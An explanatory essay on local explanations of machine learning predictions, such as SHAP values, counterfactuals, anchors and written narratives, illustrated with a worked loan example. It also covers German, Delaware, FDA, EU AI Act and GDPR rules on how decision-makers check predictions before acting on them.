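# What explanations of single machine learning predictions must do for the people who decide

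## Predictions, local explanations and the person who decides

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of computer science that develops ways of showing people how a machine learning model arrived at its output. A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to past cases, such as a bank's earlier loans, and then applies to new ones. The models that predict best often combine hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights, so nobody can follow the arithmetic by reading it. A local explanation is information about why a model made one prediction, and a global explanation is information about how it behaves across all cases. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both from lending. The statement that a low income led to the rejection of this loan is a local explanation, and the statement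 that every applicant with an income above 100,000 gets a loan is a global one.

The term "explainable AI" is generally traced to a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, but the wish for such explanations is older. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) recounts that MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. By the 1990s, researchers were trying to make sense of neural networks. Some models, usually simple ones such as small decision trees, need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. For other models, most current methods use a second algorithm to examine the finished model and produce an explanation, often just by feeding the model altered inputs and comparing the outputs. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can fail to match what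 the model does.

In many organisations, a model scores a case, and a person sees the score and perhaps an explanation before deciding whether to lend, treat or invest. Some decision-makers, including company directors, may have a legal duty to check a prediction before they act on it.

### Who the decision-maker is

The groups of people with a stake in any such system want different things from an explanation. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues distinguish six roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs. Executors make the decisions that those outputs inform. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose records went into the training data, and examiners audit or investigate the system. One person can hold several roles, as when someone planning a drive with a navigation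 app is operator, executor and decision-subject.

In this scheme, the executor is the person who makes the decision, and identifying that person can take some care. Tomsett and colleagues count senior staff as executors in their lending scenario because those staff have already set the rule that turns a score into an answer. A customer-facing employee only passes the result on to the applicant. A loan officer who is allowed to depart from the score would also be an executor. The researchers disagreed about who the executor is in medicine, because a doctor acts on the system's advice and answers for the treatment, but the patient has the last word on it.

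A model's creators want explanations that help them improve it. A refused loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused, whether there are grounds to contest the refusal, and what to change before applying again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set these three aims for explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, explicitly taking the standpoint of the person whose data the system processes. A decision-maker comes earlier, while the decision is still open, and has to judge whether the prediction should settle it. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes that explanations let people in this position see the reasoning behind a prediction and compare it with their own expertise.

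These interests can conflict. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank reveals its threshold by telling a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000. Showing the same explanation to the bank's own loan officer is harmless. Official definitions of explainability differ along similar lines. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds no commonly agreed definition. US regulators define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines it by whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. Neither definition mentions the employee who has to act on the output. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) comes closer. It follows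 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton in holding that the need for explanation arises when decision-makers have questions they can't answer with the model alone.

### A loan application

Suppose a lender uses a model, simple enough to calculate by hand, to predict the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. The model has three yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has been in her current job only a short time (T), has missed payments on earlier debts (M), and has a high income (I). The inputs are statistically independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. The lender's policy is to refuse applicants whose predicted risk is above 0.50. For this applicant all three answers are yes, and the model predicts a risk of 0.62. A loan officer sees that number and has to decide whether to follow the prediction.

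Three yes/no inputs allow only eight possible kinds of applicant, so a list of eight predictions would be a complete global explanation of the model. Real credit models have far too many combinations of inputs for such a list. Even the full list would only partly answer the officer's question, because it gives the score of 0.62 without dividing it among the three facts in the file.

One way to divide it is to suppose at first that the officer knows nothing about the applicant. The best guess at the model's output would then be its average over all applicants, 0.20. Each fact the officer learns then changes the guess. The table gives the expected prediction for every set of facts the officer might know.

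| Inputs known | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 0.20 |
| T | 0.30 |
| M | 0.40 |
| I | 0.15 |
| T and M | 0.70 |
| T and I | 0.24 |
| M and I | 0.33 |
| T, M and I | 0.62 |

### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. The table shows that this number depends on the order in which the officer learns the facts. If the officer learns of the missed payments first, the expected prediction rises from 0.20 to 0.40, an increase of 0.20. If the officer already knows about the short time in the job, learning of the missed payments raises it from 0.30 to 0.70, an increase of 0.40. Choosing the number is awkward because no order is better justified than another.

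The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all orders. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it serves to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it the method they named SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the inputs of a model. For an input $i$ the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

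Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ runs through every subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the step that $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With three inputs it is 1/3 when $i$ comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one other input precedes it. The loan application then gives

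$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.40-0.20)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.70-0.30)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.33-0.15)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.62-0.24)=0.29$$

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.30-0.20)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.70-0.40)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.24-0.15)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.62-0.33)=0.195$$

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.15-0.20)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.24-0.30)+\tfrac{1}{6}(0.33-0.40)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.62-0.70)=-0.065$$

For the loan officer, this means that, compared with the average applicant, missed payments added 29 percentage points to the predicted risk, the short time in the job added 19.5, and the high income subtracted 6.5. The three contributions sum to 0.42, the gap between 0.20 and 0.62.

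Lundberg and Lee call this summing property local accuracy and add two other conditions. Missingness requires that an input absent from the case get a contribution of zero. Consistency requires that an input's contribution not fall if the model changes so that the input's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are. They show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. This is a strong reason to prefer Shapley values if one wants a sum of contributions.

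Without the missed payments, the model would have predicted less than 0.24, though an officer might subtract 0.29 from 0.62 and conclude that it would have predicted 0.33. In the table, 0.24 is the average prediction for applicants who have a short time in the job and a high income, some with missed payments and some without. Since those with missed payments score 0.62, those without must score below the average. Subtraction gives the wrong answer because T and M interact. Alone, T raises the expected prediction by 0.10 and M raises it by 0.20, but together they raise it by 0.50. The extra 0.20 belongs to neither input alone, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them.

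Computing exact values means evaluating every subset of inputs, and each added input doubles the number of subsets. Three inputs have eight subsets and thirty have over a billion, so SHAP usually relies on approximation. Decision-tree models are an exception, because a variant named TreeSHAP finds their exact values quickly (*Quality Without Usefulness*, 2026). Many implementations also assume that the inputs are independent, which is true in the invented model but seldom in real loan data. This assumption is one source of the method's known limits. LIME, another common attribution method, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near the case and reports the linear model's weights as the importance of each input.

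### Counterfactuals, examples, rules and written accounts

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the prediction. If the loan applicant had missed no payments, and everything else had been the same, the predicted risk would have been below 0.24 and the lender would have approved the loan. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced the idea to this field, ask for the smallest change that yields the other outcome, which philosophers call the "closest possible world". They add that a varied set of counterfactuals may be more useful than the single closest one. The loan has a second counterfactual, by the same reasoning from the table: if only the applicant's time in her job had been longer, the predicted risk would have been below 0.33. She cannot undo her missed payments but can stay in her job, so the second counterfactual is the one she can use.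 The officer learns from the two together that the refusal depends on both facts and would not hold if either were wrong.

Wachter and colleagues point out that such a statement describes the model, which need not match the world. It doesn't establish whether the applicant would really be a safer borrower after another two years in her job. Martens and colleagues similarly distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from why the applicant is not creditworthy. A model can predict well from inputs that merely accompany the causes of default, and Martens and colleagues write that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two apart.

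An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, usually with their known outcomes. For the loan, the officer might see that thirty-one of fifty earlier borrowers with the same three answers defaulted. Fresz and colleagues describe a related technique for finding the training cases that influenced the prediction. Similar cases are often influential too, but a lender's archive may contain a close match that the developers never used in training. The officer can learn about similar borrowers from such a case, but not how the model produced its score.

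Rule-based explanations give conditions under which the prediction stays the same. In the loan example, any applicant with missed payments and a short time in the job gets a predicted risk above 0.50, whatever her income. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced such rules, called anchors, and defined an anchor's precision as the share of cases meeting its conditions for which the model gives the same prediction. The method looks for the shortest rule with high precision, since short rules take less effort to read and cover more cases. If the prediction is taken to be refusal or approval, the loan rule has a precision of 100 per cent. The applicant, who has a high income, scores 0.62, and a similar applicant without a high income must score above 0.70, because 0.70 is the average across both groups. The rule holds only with both conditions.

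*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats anchors as a boundary case next to attribution methods because an anchor is a rule and assigns no number to any input. An anchor and a set of Shapley values can both be correct even when they seem to contradict each other. By the Shapley values, the applicant's high income lowered her risk by 6.5 points, while income is irrelevant under the rule. Income changes the score, but for an applicant with the other two unfavorable features, it never moves the score across the lender's cutoff.

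Finally, a written explanation gives the reasons in ordinary prose. In the loan example, it might read that the model rates the applicant a high risk because she has fallen behind on earlier debts and has only just started her job, so her good income may not last. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) distinguishes a list that puts each contribution into words from a narrative that connects the contributions to explain the prediction. Fixed templates are easy to control but read stiffly, and researchers have turned to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write narratives. In Explingo, one such system, one language model writes a narrative from SHAP values and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness.

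The words that connect the numbers in an explanation need checking. The phrase "so that her good income may not last" is a guess about the world, because nothing in the invented model represents how long an income will last. A writer, human or machine, would add it to make three numbers read as a coherent account.

### Right, plausible, faithful, and reasonable-sounding

A loan officer who has read the score and the explanation may say that it all makes sense. The officer could mean that the prediction is right, so the applicant would default, or that it is plausible, meaning credible enough to act on given everything the officer knows. The officer could also mean that the explanation is faithful, meaning it matches what the model computed, or only that the explanation sounds reasonable.

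Terminology makes the confusion worse. Some authors use "faithfulness" for what Fresz and colleagues call "correctness" and Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call "explanation accuracy" in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards institute NIST. "Plausibility" has two uses. Lawyers who write about plausibility checks apply it to the advice or prediction that a person is about to rely on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use it for how convincing people find an explanation. Coherence, the degree to which an explanation agrees with what its reader already believes, is closely related to that second sense, and Fresz and colleagues insist that it is distinct from correctness.

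A prediction can be right without being plausible. A risk of 0.62 leaves room for either outcome, but the lender's policy treats it as a forecast that the applicant will default. The officer sees the applicant's high income, finds the forecast hard to believe and lends to her. She defaults within a year, so the forecast was right, even though the officer's disbelief was sincere and perhaps well grounded.

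A forecast can also be plausible and wrong. Suppose instead that the officer regards missed payments as decisive, finds the forecast credible and refuses the loan. Another lender approves the applicant, and she repays in full.

In that second story the explanation may still have been perfectly faithful. The contributions of +0.29, +0.195 and −0.065 are what the formula yields for this model, whether or not the applicant repays. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is correct. A faithful explanation of a bad prediction is useful because it may show the officer that the prediction is bad. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the reasons a person would give. Such a test favours explanations that resemble good reasoning, but the process that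 led to a wrong prediction may not have resembled it.

An explanation can sound reasonable without being faithful to the model. Martens and colleagues give the example of a credit explanation that cites employment stability when the model doesn't use it. A loan officer would probably accept that explanation. A faithful explanation can also sound absurd. Wachter and colleagues describe a person who believes that Capricorns are more trustworthy than other people. If a lender's model had learned that pattern, "she would have got the loan had she been born in early January" would be a faithful explanation. It would sound absurd because the model was flawed, and the officer would benefit from knowing about the flaw.

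An explanation that convinces without being faithful is the more dangerous of these two failures. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in explanations as an ethical issue. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes tests of XAIStories, which turns SHAP values and counterfactuals into narratives. General users found the narrative more convincing than the bare SHAP explanation in 93 per cent of cases and more convincing than the bare counterfactual in 90 per cent. Users' objective understanding of the model's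 reasoning also tended to improve when they read narratives based on SHAP. But the 93 and 90 per cent figures measure only how convincing users found the narratives, and a narrative that gave invented reasons could score as high.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Good results do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that classifies text and highlights the words supposedly behind each answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was unfaithful.

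That leaves technical tests, such as deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests in every case, because every explanation simplifies. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and which kinds of input. There is still no settled way to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a set of indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and whose results can differ from one task or model to the next. A loan officer can judge whether a prediction is plausible by thinking about the case, but has to rely on the word of whoever chose and tested the method for whether the explanation is faithful.

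## The legal duty to check a prediction before acting on it

Company directors in Germany have a legal duty to check that someone else's conclusion is plausible before relying on it. A director whose breach of duty causes the company a loss must compensate it personally. The law presumes both the breach and the fault, so the director has to disprove them. No director knows every field a company deals with, so directors rely on expert advice, which is sometimes wrong. In its ISION judgment of 20 September 2011 (case II ZR 234/09), the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, set out when a director who followed wrong advice is excused.

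### What the ISION judgment requires

In *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?*, Strohn (2012) compares that case with an earlier one and concludes that wrong advice can excuse a director, but only under strict conditions. In the later case, the directors asked a law firm whether their company could raise capital through a waiver of the return of its own shares, which were out on loan. The firm wrongly said yes, the directors went ahead, and the court held them liable. In the earlier case, a managing director asked an auditor whether his company was insolvent, which would have barred him from making further payments. The auditor wrongly said it was not, the director kept paying, and the court dismissed the claim against him.

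To rely on expert advice, a company director must consult an independent professional qualified for the question, give that adviser a full account of the company's circumstances with all the necessary documents, and carefully check whether the advice is plausible. A director who has done all this is not liable even if the advice was wrong, and does not have to answer for the adviser's own mistakes.

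Lawyers have a general duty to propose the safest legal route, but the court did not accept that duty as a substitute for a separate review of the proposal. Strohn infers that whoever drafted a plan cannot also review it, since the author will try to show that the work was sound. He thinks a company's own legal department can usually do the review if it is free to reach any answer, but he has doubts where management has already settled on a course and only wants it secured legally.

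Strohn calls the plausibility check the most problematic of the conditions. It is meant to stop directors from ordering an opinion only to protect themselves. Directors must contribute something of their own, which gives a reason to hold them responsible for adopting the adviser's view. It is easier to say what fails the check than what passes it. An opinion fails if it contradicts itself, ignores the case law of the higher courts, is visibly superficial, or favours one of several competing interests without giving reasons. The director must also read the opinion thoroughly and consider whether they understand it, as a layperson, and find it convincing. If it runs to hundreds of pages, the director must ask for a summary, because too much information can defeat the purpose. Purely oral advice is normally not enough for a difficult question, although severe time pressure that the director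 did not cause may justify an exception.

The court expects directors to read the expert's reasons and think about them, but not to redo the expert's work. Directors can do this only if the expert has given reasons.

### From an expert's opinion to a model's prediction

Fresz and colleagues report a consensus among legal scholars that the ISION conditions should also apply when directors rely on a machine learning model. Their paper focuses on company law, but they expect similar problems wherever people base decisions on predictions, including in sentencing, hiring, insurance and public administration.

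Each condition has to be adapted somewhat to apply to a model. Accuracy on past cases can show that a model is qualified for a type of question, but not that it is qualified for the case at hand. For that, Fresz and colleagues suggest looking at the model's confidence. Giving the adviser a full account is harder, because a director can tell a lawyer anything that might matter, while a model accepts only the inputs its developers chose. The loan model takes three yes/no answers, so nobody can tell it that the missed payments date from a stay in hospital. The director can use such knowledge only in the plausibility check.

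Suppose the loan from the first section is large enough for one of the lender's directors to decide on it. If the director sees only a predicted risk of 0.62, there is no reasoning in which to find a contradiction, overlooked case law or a preference for one interest over another, so none of Strohn's grounds for rejecting an opinion can apply. With the contributions of +29, +19.5 and −6.5 points, the director can look up the missed payments in the file and ask whether a high income should count for so little.

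Lawyers disagree about whether directors may use black-box models, which come without explanations. According to Fresz and colleagues, many scholars see no problem with it. Others argue that a decision based on an unexplained prediction is unfounded and therefore breaches the duty of care. Most authors seem to accept that nobody can check the plausibility of a black-box prediction in practice. Some of them propose replacing the check with a less demanding duty for directors to learn the basics of how AI applications work and to monitor the company's applications regularly.

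Fresz and colleagues reject this. They find it unclear how anyone could monitor a model without being able to trace its decisions. They also argue that the duty would require only acquiring some technical knowledge, while the real authority would pass from people to the machine. They raise the same objections to the usual organisational measures, such as appointing a chief information officer, issuing internal rules on AI, documenting decisions and training staff.

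A lender can monitor a model by comparing predicted with actual defaults, without understanding any single prediction. If they match over thousands of loans, the lender knows more about the model's reliability than most directors know about their lawyers'. The lender has less evidence for scores above 0.50, because it refuses those applicants and never learns whether they would have repaid. But even a perfect record only shows that the model is a qualified adviser. ISION also requires a check of the particular advice, and a good record would not reveal that this applicant's missed payments were a clerical error.

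Another objection to requiring explanations is that human experts don't always disclose their real reasons either, so expecting more of a model would be unfair. Fresz and colleagues reply that the law does not require equal treatment of people and machines, and they see no reason why it should not insist on better explanations from models if these are technically feasible.

Faithfulness matters more for a model's explanation than for a lawyer's opinion, which also weakens the comparison with human experts. A legal opinion contains an argument that a director can follow and a second lawyer can test against statutes and judgments, whatever the first lawyer privately thought. The three contributions in the loan case only describe the model, so if they describe it wrongly, the director has no argument to rely on instead. Fresz and colleagues consider faithfulness the hardest quality to secure.

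### Delaware's more lenient rule

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law has a counterpart to the ISION rule. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the corporation's records or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers reliance on outside experts, provided the director reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence and the expert was selected with reasonable care on the corporation's behalf.

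Fresz and colleagues treat this as comparable to ISION, and the conditions about competence and selection do correspond, but section 141(e) contains no separate plausibility check. The general duty of care requires something similar. According to the State of Delaware, courts usually consider how much time directors had to review information, what they reviewed, how critically they did so and whether they sought expert advice. But the threshold for liability is high. Courts typically ask whether the directors were grossly negligent, because shareholders would not want them to avoid risky decisions for fear of being second-guessed. A Delaware director who approved a model's recommendation after a quick look would therefore face less risk of liability than a German director who did the same.

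Section 141(e) leaves a gap for models because it covers statements by officers, employees, committees and "any other person", and software is none of these. If an analyst puts a model's prediction in a report to the board, the section covers the report as information from an employee. To get the same protection, a director who reads the prediction directly off a screen would have to argue that it belongs to the records of the corporation or that the model's vendor is the expert. Lacking the protection doesn't make a director liable, but it removes a strong defence.

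### Software for doctors in the United States

American medical law addresses the check through rules for software manufacturers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. According to the FDA, the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed decision-support software from this category if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health care professional with recommendations. Finally, it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

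The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the revised guidance rests on the same statutory framework as before. In the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency recommends four kinds of information for meeting the review criterion:

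- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is meant for;
- the inputs it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies;
- information about the individual patient, including whatever is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

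Most of this concerns the software as a whole, and only the last item is specific to the patient. However, the FDA adds that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient's case. The agency asks for this background however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. Its position is fairly close to that of the German authors who would accept general knowledge of a model in place of a check on each prediction. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may make independent review possible in another way.

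The FDA also considers whether the professional will have time to review a recommendation. It regards software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the criterion, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to examine the basis of a recommendation. The agency cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, which may lead doctors to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because no system prompted them. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings, so manufacturers of software for those settings still run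 a higher risk of regulation.

Under this rule, the professional reviews the basis of the recommendation, but the legal consequence falls on the manufacturer. If the software doesn't make that review possible, the manufacturer has to meet the requirements for medical devices. A doctor who could have reviewed the basis but didn't has not broken this rule, though the patient may still have a claim for malpractice.

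### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so Article 14 would apply to the loan model if a European lender used it. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly with the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it.

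Providers must build these possibilities into the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender would breach this duty if it let loan officers override the score but penalised them for doing so.

For most systems, the Act does not require the overseer to check each output before acting on it. The exception is the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features, where at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A loan officer must be able to question the score of 0.62, but Article 14 does not require the officer to question every score. The explanation needed to question a score is also loosely defined. Fresz and colleagues criticised the draft Act for requiring "sufficient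 transparency" without saying what would be sufficient, and they hoped that technical standards would define it.

A provider or deployer that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The employee who oversees the system faces no fine under the Act. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly beforehand. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

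### Meaningful human involvement in data protection law

European lenders have a legal reason to make sure that their loan officers think for themselves. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing a loan is the standard example. The rule does not apply if a person makes the decision, which raises the question of how much that person has to do.

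The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human oversight has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who confirms every score without opening the file does not meet that standard, and neither does one who reads each file carefully but has no power to depart from the score. In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the idea into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

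The Court of Justice of the European Union tightened the rule further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. It held that a German credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A decision therefore does not necessarily count as human just because a bank employee is involved at the end of the process.

If the human involvement is not meaningful, the decision is still lawful if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The company must then provide safeguards, including ways to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A company that wrongly treats its decisions as human will probably have none of these safeguards, and it risks a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This fine again falls on the organisation, and of the rules described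 here, only company law makes the decision-maker personally pay for failing to check.

### Recording the grounds

A director who checks a prediction carefully but keeps no record may be unable to prove the check in court, where the burden of proof lies with the director. Strohn therefore advises directors to document how they checked the opinion's plausibility, what the result was and why they found it plausible. Doing so makes them examine their own reasoning and gives them evidence if someone sues. He concedes that the reasons can be hard to state, but without them the requirement would be empty, because a court could not tell a serious check from one done for show. The opinion should also list the information the expert relied on, so that the director can later prove that the expert had all the relevant information.

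For a model, the equivalent is a record of the inputs, the model version, the prediction and the explanation as it appeared at the time. Storing only the inputs and producing the explanation again when a dispute arises is unsafe, because the lender may have retrained the model by then. Even if the model is unchanged, methods such as SHAP and LIME often rely on random sampling, so a second run can give somewhat different numbers. Their results also depend on settings that someone may have changed. The court would then see an explanation that the director never saw. Fresz and colleagues therefore ask for explanations that can be stored permanently.

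The stored explanation still doesn't show how the decision-maker interpreted it. Fresz and colleagues raise this problem for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Two doctors can look at the same highlighted patch on a scan and disagree about what the model detected, so Fresz and colleagues advise decision-makers to record their interpretation alongside the map.

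Numbers can also be interpreted in different ways. In the loan case, one officer might refuse the loan and record that missed payments and the short time in the job account for most of the risk, that the file confirms both, and that the high income does little to offset them because it comes from the job the applicant has only just started. A colleague with the same three contributions might approve the loan and record that the missed payments all fell within a stay in hospital, which was not in the model's data. Both records show that the officer checked the prediction. If the file held only the contributions, nobody could reconstruct either decision or tell whether the officer had read anything before making it.

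A standard sentence saying that the officer reviewed the prediction and found it plausible would not help much. Strohn expects the check to be specific enough to the case that the director can state facts for a court to examine. In a useful record, the decision-maker explains what they compared with the prediction, what evidence they found against it and why that evidence did not change the decision. The record also has to be written at the time of the decision, because after a borrower has defaulted, the decision-maker knows which reasons would have been good.

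The logs that AI systems produce automatically are a poor substitute for the decision-maker's own account of the grounds. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but claims against the directors of a German stock corporation expire only after five years, or ten if the company is listed. The logs also omit the human part of the decision, because they record only what the system did. The European data protection guidelines recommend that companies, when they assess the risks of their data processing, record how far people are involved in a decision and at what stage. That record describes the procedure in general, so the person who took a particular decision still has to give the grounds for it.

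## What decision-makers ask when they check a prediction

The legal rules require a check but don't list the questions it should answer, so those have to come from people who work with predictions or soon will. Most researchers have asked such people what they want from an explanation. A few have watched them use a real prediction, and what people do doesn't always match what they would have said beforehand.

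### Whether to intervene and how

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, draw on their experience of more than a hundred projects. In a typical project, a model lists the people or buildings most at risk, and someone then decides whom to help or what to inspect. They identify five uses for explanations in this work. Developers use them to look for errors in the model, and policymakers use them to judge whether to adopt it. "Action-takers", such as social workers and employment counsellors, use them to decide whether to intervene and which intervention to choose. The people affected use them to try to contest a decision or improve their chances next time.

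The action-takers are the decision-makers here, and they ask whether to intervene because even a good model is often wrong. Suppose a city wants to find homes with lead hazards but can inspect only a hundred. If 5 per cent of all homes have a hazard, random inspections will find about five. If a model is right about 30 per cent of the homes it flags, inspecting a hundred of those will find about thirty, six times as many, but the other seventy will have no hazard. Amarasinghe and colleagues hope that explanations can help inspectors recognise some of these false alarms. An inspector who sees that a prediction rests on factors that seem unrelated to lead could skip that home and visit another.

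Skipping a flagged home helps only if its replacement is more likely to have a hazard. An inspector who skipped flagged homes at random would probably find fewer hazards, because the replacements come from further down the model's list. A useful explanation therefore has to help the inspector tell wrong predictions from right ones, and making the inspector more sceptical in general achieves nothing. The loan officer has a similar problem. If the score of 0.62 is accurate, 38 of every 100 applicants with that score would repay, but the score doesn't show which ones.

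Decision-makers ask how to intervene because a risk score does not include a remedy. A student may be at risk of not finishing school because of a difficult course, bullying, transport, illness or family duties, and each calls for different help. Amarasinghe and colleagues also describe systems that predict which police officers are likely to be involved in misconduct or unjustified force. If the explanation points to an officer's recent assignments, and the records show a series of high-stress call-outs, a supervisor could move the officer to calmer duties.

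The researchers concede that explanations are not truly causal, so experts in the field have to help connect them to interventions. The researchers also want explanations to use inputs the reader understands. For example, a senior police officer can understand a high number of investigations in the last 15 years, but not a "positive first principal component of arrest data".

This taxonomy comes from people who build models and did not survey the action-takers. It is a good account of the decisions that explanations could serve, but weaker evidence of what the people making those decisions would ask.

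### What people say they want

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, interviewed 32 laypeople for about an hour each in a study called EUCA. The participants imagined using AI for four tasks: estimating the price of their house, checking their risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a tool that recognises birds. The researchers first asked participants what information they would need for a given purpose, such as settling a disagreement with the AI. They then gave participants cards with different kinds of explanation to choose from and rank.

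Participants were more interested in an explanation when a prediction did not match their expectations. Some would not have bothered to read one if the prediction matched. After a mismatch, some lost trust and would have ignored the AI or asked a human expert, but most wanted to know why. Many asked for a list of key factors so they could see where the AI's reasoning differed from their own. Participants also wanted to check whether the AI had all the information they had, and to correct or add to it where necessary.

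Participants preferred different explanations for different purposes. For an unexpected prediction, they chose feature attributions in 28 of 46 cases, similar examples in 25 and counterfactuals in 13. For improving a predicted outcome, they chose counterfactuals in 18 of 22 cases, and for writing a report they chose rules in 12 of 14. They also tended to assume that the inputs in a feature attribution act independently and cause the outcome. A reader who assumed independence in the loan model would not realize that missed payments and a short time in the job raise the risk far more together than separately.

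These are all things participants said they wanted when thinking about their own house, health, car or exam. They were both making the decision and affected by it, which may explain some of their interest in how to improve the outcome. A loan officer deciding on someone else's application has less use for that information.

Professionals often know things about a case that a system does not. *Mind the (Persuasion) Gap* (Chromik, Fincke and Butz, 2020) reports interviews with three project managers and two project controllers in construction. When part of a building project needs more money, they decide which other part to take it from. They had no formal method for this and relied on experience and reports. Their questionnaire answers indicated that they wanted control, personal involvement and adequate data.

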